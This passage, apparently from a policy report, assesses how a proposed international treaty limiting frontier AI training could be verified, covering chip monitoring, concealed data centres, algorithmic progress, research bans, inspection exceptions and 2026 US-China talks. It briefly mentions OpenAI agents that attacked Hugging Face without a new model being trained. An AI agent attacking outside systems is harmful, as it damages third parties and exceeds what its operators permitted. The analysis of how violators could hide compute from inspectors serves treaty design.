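| Software that classifies workloads | Whether chips are training AI | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Meters built into chips | How much computation a chip has done | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |
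| Supply-current measurements | Whether a chip is running the declared work | Experiments on an Nvidia H200 |
| Recorders for outside network traffic | Evidence for later checks | Schematic design |

The classifying software identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests. But Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work, and a treaty has to deal with such operators. Ansari also argues that equipment need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. The IAEA already relies on this principle for its seals.

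A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely on people in data centres and on power switches. This would be intrusive and expensive, but it would not require new technology.

### Secret data centres

A government could sign a treaty and hide some of its chips. Satellites can find a data centre with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips, mainly from its cooling equipment. A centre with 1,000 looks much like a hospital or supermarket from above, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program examined satellite images and found every data centre above 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four below that. They say that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out if a government actively conceals it.

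Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same rate, 100 H100s would need about four months, and 10,000 would need 28 hours. A violator could therefore break the draft's main limit with a cluster far too small for a satellite to find. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP, the training compute threshold for a frontier model under California's law, in 12 days.

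But the 10^24 FLOP limit is deliberately low. Models already on the market in 2025 had used more, so a country that slightly exceeded the limit would break the treaty without coming close to superintelligence. Inspectors would have to search for hidden chips mainly at the start, because new chips would come from monitored factories and old ones would wear out. Sales records can help with the search, and researchers have already traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips counted worldwide to their owners. The MIRI draft would also offer whistleblowers asylum, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

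These replies are persuasive for a container of chips, but less so for a government hiding 100,000 chips. Such a project would be hard to conceal and might well leak, but another government would take a serious risk by relying on that.

### Better algorithms

A fixed limit on training computation would soon permit the models it was meant to prevent, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls to a third each year. After four years, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take 1/81 of that, and 16 unregistered H100s could train it in nine days instead of two years. If the computation needed fell to a sixth each year, the same reduction would take about two and a half years.

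The draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, follow their careers and place auditors in some organisations. The draft estimates that the leading companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, so monitoring them may be feasible. It acknowledges that a few people with ordinary computers and a new idea would be hard to detect. In the United States, a ban on publishing such research would also face a free-speech challenge.

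*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses how the need for computing power, the scarcity of experts and the likely automation of research affect a ban on frontier AI research. Automation could help inspectors, because AI systems that do research need chips that can be monitored, but it could also hinder them by leaving fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. A research ban looks much harder to verify than a limit on chips, but without a research ban the limit on chips would gradually lose its effect.

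The draft also lets existing models run freely, because in 2025 they didn't seem capable enough to speed up AI research dangerously. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a similar plan and warns that once models are catastrophically dangerous to run, states would have to monitor even small clusters that could run them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage without anyone training a new model. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably need rules on using models as well as training them, and inspectors have fewer ways to check use than training.

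### Great powers and inspectors

Powerful states write themselves exceptions to treaty inspections. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites the IAEA may inspect. The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. A data centre can hold military plans, company secrets and millions of people's messages, so the United States and China would both have reasons to refuse inspections of their data centres.

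The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors when they were enemies. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let each country monitor the gates of a former missile plant on the other's territory for 13 years, and a 1991 treaty led to hundreds of inspections. Both sides wanted limits but didn't trust each other enough to do without checks. But these arrangements proved fragile. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

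The MIRI draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, with more automatic equipment and fewer foreign visitors. This would make the treaty easier to sign, but a government that wanted to cheat would choose a military site. Rival states might agree to inspections at chip factories and commercial data centres, but they seem much less likely to open their intelligence agencies' computers to inspectors.

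### What the United States and China have said

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 25 September 2026. According to the White House, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due by November, and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports the agreement.

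*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump said he would leave American regulation "exactly where it is". About a week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026).

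In November the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that people must remain involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. The promise covers only the use of AI, so it would not stop either country from training a larger model. None of the agreements announced in these months limits training or lets one country inspect the other's data centres.
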